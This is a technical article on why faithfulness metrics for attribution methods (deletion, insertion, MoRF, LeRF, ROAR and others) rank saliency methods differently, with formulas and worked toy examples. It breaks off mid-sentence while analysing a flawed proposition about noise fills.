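# Why faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods differently

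## How faithfulness metrics score and rank attribution methods

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and scores each feature of the input by how much it mattered to that output. The features may be an image's pixels or patches, the words of a text or the entries in a loan application. For images, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map.

Different attribution methods produce different maps for the same prediction. Nobody has the correct map to compare them with, because that would require already knowing how the network decides. Researchers therefore use faithfulness metrics (some papers call them fidelity metrics), which are meant to measure how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does. These metrics often rank the methods differently, sometimes in opposite orders, even when applied to the same model and the same maps.

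An auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic may pick different attribution methods under different metrics, and so get different reasons for the same loan refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) conclude in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the choice of metric is not a neutral measurement decision, because it partly determines which explanation counts as faithful.

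Judging attribution maps by eye is unreliable, because a sensible-looking map may have little to do with the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road is then right about the model, but it scores badly against a box that a person drew around the car. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built an extreme case from a linear digit classifier, whose weights show how it makes each decision. They changed the weights on the top-left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. The change raised every class's score equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the share of maps with their highest point on the digit fell from 100% to 0%, although the maps were exactly right before and after the change.

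### The attribution methods that recur

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for the class in question, and $x_i$ for feature $i$ of the input $x$.

- Saliency, or plain gradient: the derivative of $f$ with respect to each pixel, usually without its sign. It measures how far the score would move if the pixel changed slightly.
- Gradient times input: the same derivative multiplied by the pixel's value.
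- Integrated Gradients: the gradient averaged along a straight line from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$ (often a black image) to $x$, then multiplied by $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$.
- SmoothGrad: the average of many maps, each computed on a copy of the input with fresh random noise. SmoothGrad-squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. All three work on top of plain gradients or of Integrated Gradients.
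- Guided Backpropagation: a gradient computation that passes back only positive signals, and only through units that were active.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): a backward pass that shares the output score out among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. Deep Taylor decomposition derives such sharing rules from a Taylor expansion at every layer.
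- SHAP: an approximation to Shapley values from game theory, which average the effect of adding a feature over all the sets of other features that might already be present.
- Occlusion: cover one patch at a time and record the drop in $f$.
- RISE: cover random parts of the image thousands of times. A pixel's importance is the average score over the trials in which it stayed visible.
- Grad-CAM: weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, add them up and stretch the result to the size of the image. The result is a coarse blob.

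The numbers in these maps can measure different things. For the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, the plain gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input gives $(3, 5)$, as do Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Shapley values with a baseline of zero, so these methods rank the second feature higher. As Wang and Wang observe, the gradient measures sensitivity, whereas the other numbers are contributions that add up to the output. Both answers are correct, but a metric that tests for contributions will give the gradient a lower score.

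### One removal test, step by step

Most faithfulness metrics are based on the idea that if an attribution map correctly shows which pixels matter, destroying those pixels should lower the model's score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this into a procedure for colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

1. Cut the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each about 0.157% of the area, and rank them by attribution.
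2. Replace the top-ranked square with a fill, here random values from a uniform distribution. Then replace the next one, and go on for 100 steps, by which point 15.7% of the image is gone.
3. Record $f$ after every step, which gives a falling curve.
4. Reduce the curve to one number, the area under or over it.
5. Average that number over many images (5,040 from each of three data sets, with ten repeats to even out the random fill).
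6. Do the same for each attribution method, and rank the methods by their averages.

In that 2015 experiment, LRP came first on all three data sets. On one of them, a collection of scenes, a random ordering of the squares beat plain-gradient maps. Random ordering is a standard control, and it can beat other methods too. When Wang and Wang ran a similar test on the image classifier VGG-16, random removal lowered the score faster than removal guided by Grad-CAM. They did not take this as proof that random maps explain better. A likely cause is that scattered holes damage texture across the whole picture, whereas removal guided by Grad-CAM takes out one region and leaves the rest intact.

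A steep drop in the score can also mislead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) found that Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop of the three methods it compared. In its example, a photograph of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels were removed, though it still looked almost intact to a person. The method had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, and removing them amounted to an adversarial attack (a small change that fools the network). Whether the map counts as faithful depends on what one wants to learn from it.

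The choice of fill for removed pixels also matters, because a digital image has no "missing" value. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs. The mean colour of the data set (zero, after the usual normalisation) is simple, but it barely changes pixels that were already close to the mean, and it creates sharp edges. Random noise destroys more information but creates even more artificial detail. Blur avoids sharp edges but may leave the information in place. Inpainting, which reconstructs the removed region from its surroundings, looks the most natural but may also restore the removed information. The underlying concern is that the altered images may be out of distribution. A network that was not trained on images full of grey squares may respond to them in ways that have little to do with its normal behaviour.

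### Two removal orders under four names

Removing the top-ranked features first is called MoRF, most relevant first (some papers write MIF, most important first). The reverse order is LeRF, least relevant first (or LIF, least important first). Under LeRF, a good map keeps the score high for a long time, because the early removals take away only features the model did not need.

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features, $B_k$ the $k$ lowest-ranked, and $x^{\setminus S}$ the input with the features in $S$ replaced by the fill. For a run of $L$ steps,

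$$\text{MoRF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{\setminus T_k}\big), \qquad \text{LeRF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{\setminus B_k}\big).$$

A low MoRF area is good, and a high LeRF area is good. Samek and colleagues used the area over the MoRF curve, or AOPC, averaged over images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{\setminus T_k}\big)\Big].$$

AOPC equals $\frac{L}{L+1}$ times the difference between $f(x)$ and the MoRF area, so ranking methods from highest to lowest AOPC gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest MoRF area.

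Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the names deletion and insertion. Deletion is the MoRF area over a run that removes everything. Insertion starts from an image made of nothing but fill, puts the features back from the top of the ranking down, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. It sounds like a separate test. But an image that holds only its $k$ best features is the same image as one that has lost its $d-k$ worst, where $d$ is the number of features:

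$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{\setminus B_{d-k}}\big).$$

Insertion uses the images of the LeRF run in reverse order, so Gevaert and colleagues conclude that insertion and the LeRF area coincide when the run covers all $d$ features. Strictly, the two sums differ by $\big(f(x) - f(x^{\setminus B_d})\big)/d$, because only the insertion sum includes the intact image and only the LeRF sum includes the empty one. This difference is the same for every attribution map, so it cannot affect a ranking.

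Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches, which a map ranks head, body, grass, sky, and the intact image scores 0.90. Removing the patches in that order gives scores of 0.50, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, for a MoRF area of 0.17. Removing them in reverse gives 0.90, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.02, for a LeRF area of 0.625. Inserting them in the original order gives 0.70 (the head alone), 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90, for an insertion score of 0.845. The insertion score exceeds the LeRF area by 0.22, which is (0.90 − 0.02)/4.

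When one method wins on deletion and another on insertion, the conflict is the same as one between MoRF and LeRF, provided that both tests use the same fill and run to completion. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels to keep the images realistic. At that cutoff, LeRF covers only nearly intact images, while insertion would cover only nearly empty ones.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch hides. Their two scores therefore match the MoRF and LeRF pair only roughly.

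*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. This argument is weaker over a full run, where both curves cover the whole distance between the two images. It still partly holds, since a deletion curve is usually steepest near the real image and an insertion curve near the blank one. The paper also observes that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Its own method led on deletion, the metric it recommends, and RISE did well on insertion.

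Some researchers combine both directions into one score. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve. Insertion minus deletion ranks methods in the same order as SRG if the fill is the same and the run is complete.

### Metrics without a removal curve

A removal curve uses only the order of the features, while other metrics also use the sizes of the attributions. The simplest of these removes one feature at a time, measures each drop $f(x) - f(x^{\setminus\{i\}})$, and computes the correlation between the drops and the attributions. The best score is 1. Occlusion scores 1 by construction if it uses the same features and the same fill, because its attributions are those drops.

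Removing one feature at a time misses the joint effects of features. Sensitivity-n therefore removes random groups of $n$ features and correlates the drop in the model's output for each group with the sum of that group's attributions. Gevaert and colleagues use 100 random groups per image. Faithfulness correlation and μ-fidelity are similar metrics.

Infidelity replaces removal with any random change $I$ to the input. The attribution vector $\phi$ predicts that subtracting $I$ will lower the score by $\phi^\top I$, and the metric is the average squared error of that prediction:

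$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower score is better. The score depends heavily on which changes to the input are chosen. For very small changes, the plain gradient is close to the ideal answer because it predicts their effect well, but it may be a poor answer when whole squares are removed. The score also depends on the scale of the attribution map, so Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each map by the factor that gives it the best score.

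For text, researchers often use a pair of metrics. Let $R$ be a set of words that an explanation selects, for instance the ten with the highest attributions. Shanklin and colleagues give the definitions as

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f\big(x^{R}\big),$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the words in $R$. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. Without the selected words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55, where higher is better, and sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better in spite of the name. Comprehensiveness is the drop at a single point on the MoRF curve, and sufficiency is the shortfall at a single point on the insertion curve, so the two removal orders turn up again here.

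### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to try to address the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. ROAR computes a map for every image in the data set, removes the top-ranked fraction of pixels from each, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on altered test images. It repeats this for larger fractions and for each attribution method. Because the new model is trained on images that contain the fill, a loss of accuracy should come from lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. Methods that cause a larger loss score better.

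Keep-and-retrain (KAR) reverses ROAR by keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining the model, so a small drop in accuracy is good. Hooker and colleagues found that KAR separated the methods far less well than ROAR, with all of them scoring in a similar range. Under ROAR, the basic methods did worse than a random choice of pixels at every fraction they tested.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC measures the model under examination, while ROAR measures a series of retrained models and so reveals more about which features of the data set carry information. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. If a network ignores a useful cue, a faithful map of that network should ignore it too, but a retrained network can learn to use it. The retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation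 for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. ROAD (RemOve And Debias) tests the original model instead and uses a fill designed to hide which pixels are gone. ROAR nevertheless remains popular. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which questions ROAR's reliability, lists eleven papers that used ROAR as a benchmark, the latest from 2025.

| Metric | What it measures | Good score |
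|---|---|---|
| MoRF area (MIF), deletion | Model's score as the top-ranked features go first | Low |
| AOPC | Area over the MoRF curve | High |
| LeRF area (LIF) | Model's score as the bottom-ranked features go first | High |
| Insertion | Model's score as the top-ranked features return to an empty input | High |
| SRG | LeRF area minus MoRF area | High |
| Correlation metrics, Sensitivity-n | Match between attributions and drops in score | High |
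| Infidelity | Squared error of the predicted change in score | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in score without the selected words | High |
| Sufficiency | Drop in score with only the selected words | Low |
| ROAR | Loss of accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining | High |
| KAR | Loss of accuracy after keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining | Low |

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

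Once two metrics have each ranked the same methods, Spearman's rank correlation says how far they agree. For each method, take the difference $\delta$ between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With $n$ methods and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two metrics rank the methods in the same order, 0 when the rankings have no relation, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. If one metric ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, each method moves by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. If the second ranking is C, D, A, B instead, each method moves by two places, the squared differences add up to 16, and $\rho = -0.6$.

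Shanklin and colleagues use a stricter, pairwise notion. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if the metrics rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model score and input. A single example establishes non-equivalence, whereas a rank correlation shows how much the disagreement matters on real models.

Insertion and deletion can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, scored four standard methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with zero as the fill for both metrics. On insertion, the order was Grad-CAM (0.364), saliency (0.148), SmoothGrad (0.129) and Integrated Gradients (0.113). On deletion, where lower is better, it was Integrated Gradients (0.113), SmoothGrad (0.119), saliency (0.140) and Grad-CAM (0.303). This is an exact reversal, so Spearman's $\rho$ is −1. Their faithfulness score, insertion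 minus deletion, puts Grad-CAM first again with 0.061. With only four methods, an exact reversal would occur by chance in one of 24 random orders. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are also nearly tied on both metrics, so most of the disagreement is about Grad-CAM.

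## Four attribution methods and an edge detector on one image classifier

Average scores like those of Kasmi and colleagues show that two metrics disagree, but not why. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) allows a closer look because it applied several metrics to one small network and included a map that did not depend on the network. Tomsett and colleagues used statistics from psychological testing to test whether faithfulness metrics give consistent results. They had first tried to build images for which the correct map was known, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. They therefore settled for testing reliability, which a metric needs in order to be valid but which does not guarantee that it measures the right thing.

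Tomsett and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The classifier labelled 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and they used all 10,000 to test the metrics.

The maps came from four attribution methods: the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, and a version of SHAP for neural networks. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, meaning that those pixels count against the predicted class. The other two give no negative scores.

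The fifth map came from a Sobel filter, an edge detector that gives high values wherever the image changes sharply. Edge maps look much like the maps of several attribution methods, but they are the same for any network, even an untrained one. An attribution method has access to the network, so it ought to beat them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* used the Sobel filter as a control for the same reason, and found that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than the filter under ROAR.

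Tomsett and colleagues scored the maps with three metrics:

- AOPC under MoRF, removing one pixel at a time up to 100 of the 1,024. Higher is better.
- AOPC under LeRF, also up to 100 pixels. Because AOPC measures the drop in the model's score, lower is better here.
- The single-pixel correlation between attributions and drops in score, which they call faithfulness, $F$. To save computing time they used the same 100 randomly chosen pixel positions in every image.

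They ran each metric with two fills, the mean colour of the data set and random colours. For comparison, they also removed pixels in 100 random orders.

### The two removal orders pick opposite winners

Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first with the mean fill, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. The fill also affected the lower ranks, where deep Taylor and plain gradients tied with the mean fill but plain gradients ranked higher with random colours. The edge detector generally ranked low, as it should.

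Under LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor scored best, SHAP was third and gradient times input was last. The order was the same for both fills. SHAP and gradient times input did worse than removing pixels at random. The methods that did best on one test did badly on the other, but the ranking was not exactly reversed. If it had been, SHAP would have come last under LeRF with random colours.

The single-pixel correlation averaged close to zero for every method. The order of the methods again depended on the fill, although the edge detector ranked last with both fills.

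A method can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other because they test different parts of the map. With 100 removals out of 1,024, MoRF tests roughly the top tenth of a map and LeRF the bottom tenth, so the two tests never remove the same pixel. Interactions between features can also make the two tests disagree. The edge detector's top LeRF score is a more serious problem. Its map contains no information about the network, so a good LeRF score alone is not evidence that a map describes the network.

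### Flat regions are cheap to remove

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The first is that the edge detector and deep Taylor both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, so LeRF removes these areas first. Painting part of a plain sky in the mean colour removes little information that would help to tell a ship from a truck. The model's score therefore stays high, and the map does well on LeRF.

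The same property makes these maps score worse under MoRF, because filling in the pixels along an edge does not remove the edge. In a row of six pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, the edge lies between the third and fourth pixels, so an edge map ranks those two highest. If the mean is 0.5, filling them with it gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8. The row still goes from dark to bright, and the network can still detect the change. So even if the network relied on edges and the edge map happened to be right, MoRF with a mean fill might not show it.

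Random colours break up an edge more thoroughly, so if this explanation is right, edge-like maps should do better under MoRF with that fill. Both the edge detector and deep Taylor did improve.

This explanation fits the LeRF results less well. Random colours turn a plain sky speckled, a much bigger change than the slightly different shade of blue that the mean fill produces. If edge-like maps won under LeRF only because the mean fill hardly alters flat areas, they should have lost some of their lead with random colours, yet the order of the methods stayed the same. Perhaps flat areas are mostly background, where a few odd pixels have little effect on the network's output whatever their colour.

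### Negative scores and confident predictions

The other explanation concerns gradient times input and SHAP, the two methods that give some pixels negative scores. For these methods, "least relevant first" means starting with the pixels that have the most negative scores, not those with scores closest to zero. These pixels supposedly count against the predicted class, so removing them should make the model more confident.

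But the network already classified 59% of the test images with a confidence above 0.99. When Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, gradient times input and SHAP did better than random under LeRF. They concluded that negative scores on confident predictions contribute to the poor LeRF results.

A likely mechanism is that a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose that removing some negative pixels triples the odds in favour of the predicted class. A prediction of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) then rises to 0.92, but a prediction of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) rises only to 0.997. If the removal instead cuts the odds to a third, the prediction of 0.99 falls to 0.97, a loss about three times as large as the gain. When the classifier is already confident, correctly finding the pixels that count against the class therefore barely improves a method's score, but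 each mistake still worsens it.

This ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) measured the logit, the model's raw class score before conversion to a probability, which has no upper limit. On ordinarily trained networks, removing the most negative pixels first still lowered the logit immediately. They then trained new networks with random pixels and small squares set to zero in some of the training images, so that images with pixels removed would resemble the training images. On these networks the logit first rose and then fell, as it should if the negative scores are right.

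The effect on the scores was large. Brocki and Chung used the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, another name for the SRG. On CIFAR-10, gradient times input rose from 8.0 to 47.0. Integrated Gradients scored higher without its signs on the ordinary network (21.9 versus 14.0) but higher with them on the new one (59.6 versus 34.9). The training lowered accuracy only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.7%.

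So much of the penalty on negative scores seems to come from how ordinary networks react to unfamiliar holes in the image. The experiment shows that signed maps can do well under LeRF when a model can handle missing pixels, but it cannot prove that the original network's signed maps were correct, because the new network produces different maps.

### Reading the correlations between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also measured how far the metrics agree on individual maps. They took one attribution method at a time, scored its map for every test image with two metrics, and computed Spearman's $\rho$ across the images. This compares rankings of images rather than rankings of methods, so it shows whether SHAP, for example, does well on the same images according to both metrics.

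A low AOPC is good under LeRF and a high value is good on the other metrics, so a negative correlation between LeRF and another metric means that they agree.

| Pair of metrics | Sign that means agreement | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ and MoRF | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| $F$ and LeRF | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
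| MoRF and LeRF | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random colours and MoRF with mean fill | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Except in the last row, all values are for the mean fill, and the AOPC values are for 100 removed pixels.

Tomsett and colleagues describe $F$ as slightly anti-correlated with LeRF. Because a better attribution should raise one score and lower the other, this is weak agreement, about as weak as that between $F$ and MoRF. MoRF and LeRF do conflict. All five correlations between them are positive, which means that a method tends to do badly under LeRF on the images where it does well under MoRF. For SHAP the correlation is 0.77, the same as between its MoRF scores with the two different fills.

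Differences between the images, rather than between the maps, may explain part of this conflict. The network probably loses confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed. Such an image has a large drop under MoRF, which counts as good, and a large drop under LeRF, which counts as bad. That alone would produce a positive correlation between the two drops, even if all the maps were equally faithful.

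Two other results fit this reading. Across images, the MoRF scores of different attribution methods had average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the edge detector was left out, which suggests that much of the score depends on the image. Maps of frogs also had better MoRF scores but worse LeRF scores than maps of other classes, as one would expect if predictions for frogs were easy to disrupt. One could test the idea by subtracting each image's average drop under random removal before computing the correlations.

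However, fragile images cannot explain why the best method differs between the two orders. Every method was tested on the same 10,000 images, so any fragility was the same for all of them.

### Rankings that change from image to image

The average scores also hide a lot of variation between images. With 10,000 images the averages are very precise, but a user usually wants to know which map to trust for one image. Tomsett and colleagues therefore ranked the attribution methods separately for each image and computed Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean fill and 100 removed pixels, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked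 near the bottom. Without the edge detector, the value fell to 0.37, and using random colours instead of the mean fill lowered it further to 0.13. Gevaert and colleagues later found mostly low values too, with 14 methods on eight data sets. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained networks on masked images with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. This raised $\alpha$ on average, but on a data set of car photographs it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

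### How far one network's results reach

Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that faithfulness metrics can be unreliable and inconsistent, not as a general finding about how often this happens. One network is enough to show this, because it provides counterexamples to the assumptions that MoRF and LeRF measure the same thing and that only a faithful map can score well under LeRF.

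The numbers could easily be different elsewhere. The network was small, the images were tiny, and the runs stopped after a tenth of the pixels. Reliability can also depend on the model. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same $\alpha$ test to a metric that measures how much of the positive attribution in a mosaic of four photographs falls on those of the right class. For ImageNet mosaics, $\alpha$ was 0.71 with one network (ResNet-50), but with another (VGG-11) it stayed below 0.6 on every data set they tried. Larger benchmarks are needed to test whether the conflict between metrics persists across many models.

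The experiment also does not show which metric is right. The researchers who ran it recommend that developers of new metrics look for ways to trick them, as the edge detector tricks LeRF, and that developers of attribution methods use several metrics instead of one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting results, cites the experiment in recommending that researchers use several different metrics and report where they disagree. Running both metrics at least exposes the conflict here. A researcher who ran only LeRF would have had reason to prefer deep Taylor, while one who ran only MoRF would have chosen gradient times input or SHAP.

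## When two metrics must disagree: proofs and small examples

The results on CIFAR-10 have several possible causes, including flat regions, negative scores and runs that stop after a tenth of the pixels. In a model with two or three features, we can list every possible ranking, compute every score by hand and see which property of the model makes two metrics disagree.

### When deletion and insertion cannot disagree

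Suppose that the model's score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, and that the fill is fixed. Write $f_\varnothing$ for the score of an input made of nothing but fill, and $c_i$ for the amount that feature $i$ adds to it. Keeping only the $k$ top-ranked features gives $f_\varnothing$ plus their contributions. Removing them gives $f_\varnothing$ plus all the other contributions. Between them, the two altered inputs contain every contribution exactly once:

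$$f\big(x^{T_k}\big) + f\big(x^{\setminus T_k}\big) = f(x) + f_\varnothing.$$

Adding this up over all $d$ steps gives

$$\text{insertion sum} + \text{deletion sum} = d\,\big(f(x) + f_\varnothing\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the features, so a ranking with a lower deletion sum has an insertion sum that is higher by the same amount, and the two metrics rank all explanations alike. This also holds for averages over many images, because each image's constant is the same for every attribution method. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) proved an equivalent result in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. They showed that, for an additive score, the insertion curve rises above the straight line between its endpoints by the same area by which the deletion curve falls below it.

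The identity can also be used to test for additivity. In the comparison by Kasmi and colleagues, which used the same fill for both metrics, insertion and deletion add up to 0.667 for Grad-CAM, 0.288 for saliency, 0.248 for SmoothGrad and 0.226 for Integrated Gradients. If the score were additive, the four totals would be equal. Grad-CAM's total is probably higher because it divides an image into large connected regions, so the network can still recognise something in both parts. The other maps scatter their top pixels, which may leave both parts unreadable.

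Full deletion and insertion runs on one input can conflict only if features interact. MoRF and LeRF runs that stop early can conflict even without interaction. Take four features that contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an additive score. From most to least important, map A ranks them 4, 2, 1, 3 and map B ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1. After one removal, A does better under MoRF because the score drops by 4 rather than 3, while B does better under LeRF because the score drops by 1 rather than 3. Over the full run, B does better on both. Its scores after each removal sum to 11 against A's 13 under MoRF, where lower is better, and to 19 against 17 under LeRF, where higher is better. Tomsett and colleagues also stopped early, which could explain part of the reversal they found.

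### Features that can stand in for each other

Now take a classifier that scores film reviews for negativity. It gives 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful" (or both), and adds 0.4 if the review contains "boring". Call the three words $a$, $b$ and $c$. A review containing all three words scores 1, and a review containing none of them scores 0.

Suppose an explanation ranks the words $a, c, b$. Removing "awful" leaves the score at 1.0, because "dreadful" is still there. Removing "boring" as well lowers it to 0.6, and removing the last word brings it to 0, so the deletion sum is 1.6. Inserting the words in the same order gives 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, a sum of 2.6. The order $c, a, b$ gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0 on deletion (1.2) and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0 on insertion (2.4). Each order therefore wins one metric. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ changes nothing, so three rows cover all six possible orders:

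| Order | Deletion sum (low is good) | Insertion sum (high is good) | SRG, from sums (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, c, b$ | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| $c, a, b$ | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| $a, b, c$ | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Spearman's $\rho$ between the deletion and insertion rankings of these three rows is −0.5. No order is best on both metrics.

The cause is redundancy between the two synonyms. When only one of them is in the top group, both the kept text and the remaining text receive the 0.6. Each such step adds 0.6 to the total of the two sums, which would otherwise be 3. The order $a, c, b$ separates the synonyms for two steps and totals 4.2, while the other two orders separate them for one step and total 3.6 each.

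Hama and colleagues give a general formula that splits the score into the effect of each feature on its own and an interaction $\Delta_u$ for every larger set of features $u$. An interaction enters the insertion sum only once every member of $u$ is in place. Here the synonyms $a$ and $b$ have an interaction of −0.6, because together they add 0.6 instead of 1.2. Insertion therefore favours leaving one synonym until last, which delays the penalty. Deletion favours removing them close together, because removing one doesn't lower the score while the other remains.

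The insertion winner is a strange explanation because it has to rank "boring" between "awful" and "dreadful", which the model treats identically. A method that respects this symmetry gives those two words equal scores, so they end up next to each other. Shapley values, for example, are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives the order $c, a, b$. When both directions count, the winning order, $a, c, b$, does no better than a random order does on average. Its SRG is exactly zero, and Hama and colleagues prove, in slightly different notation, that a random order has an expected SRG of zero with or without interactions.

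*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) looks for rankings that optimise both areas. It scores methods by insertion minus deletion, which gives the two metrics equal weight and would choose $c, a, b$ here, even though another order scores better on insertion.

If the 0.6 requires both words, as with "not" and "good", both rankings reverse. The order $a, c, b$ then has the better deletion sum (0.4 against 0.6), and $c, a, b$ has the better insertion sum (1.8 against 1.4). The order that scores better on each metric therefore depends on whether either feature is enough alone or both are required, and a real network probably contains both kinds of pair.

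The synonyms also make metrics disagree when they score a selected set of words. The pair {awful, boring} has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because it keeps the whole score, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.4. The pair {awful, dreadful} has a worse sufficiency of 0.4 and a better comprehensiveness of 0.6. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) studies the general case. It defines a set as sufficient if keeping it roughly preserves the output, and necessary if removing it brings the output close to its baseline value. A sufficient set may not be necessary, because important features can remain outside it.

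That paper also gives conditions under which one set can be both sufficient and necessary. If the sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, the necessary set likewise stays necessary, and the tolerance is small enough, then such a set exists and has fewer features than the two sets put together. In the film review, that set is all three words, which resolves the conflict but no longer shows which of the words matter most.

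### The fill can decide which method wins

Even for a linear model, where deletion and insertion always agree, the best explanation can depend on the fill. For example, $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ has a score of 5 at the input $(3, 1)$. With a fill of zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so the best explanation ranks $x_1$ first. If the fill is instead the average value of each feature, say 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by only 0.5 and removing $x_2$ still lowers it by 2, so the best explanation ranks $x_2$ first.

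For weights $w_i$ and fill values $r_i$, the best order sorts the features by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Gradient times input computes this quantity when the fill is zero. Integrated Gradients computes it for any fill, if its baseline equals the fill. An evaluator can therefore favor a method by choosing the fill that method assumes.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, set out to prove that the fill selects the winner even for linear models. They present two propositions, one for zero fill and one for random noise. With zero fill, they conclude that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all minimise the deletion sum. To see why, let $u_i$ be the feature removed at step $i$. Its contribution is missing from that step and from every later one, so

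$$\text{Deletion sum} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}.$$

The feature removed first has the largest multiplier, so removing features in decreasing order of $w_i x_i$ makes the deletion sum small. All four methods produce this order on a linear model if Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE also use zero as their baseline. The published proof omits the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

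The proposition about noise has a more serious error. Picard and colleagues "remove" a feature by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it, and conclude that the best order puts the largest weight first, as plain gradients and SmoothGrad do. But the added noise averages ½, so it raises the score whenever the weight is positive:

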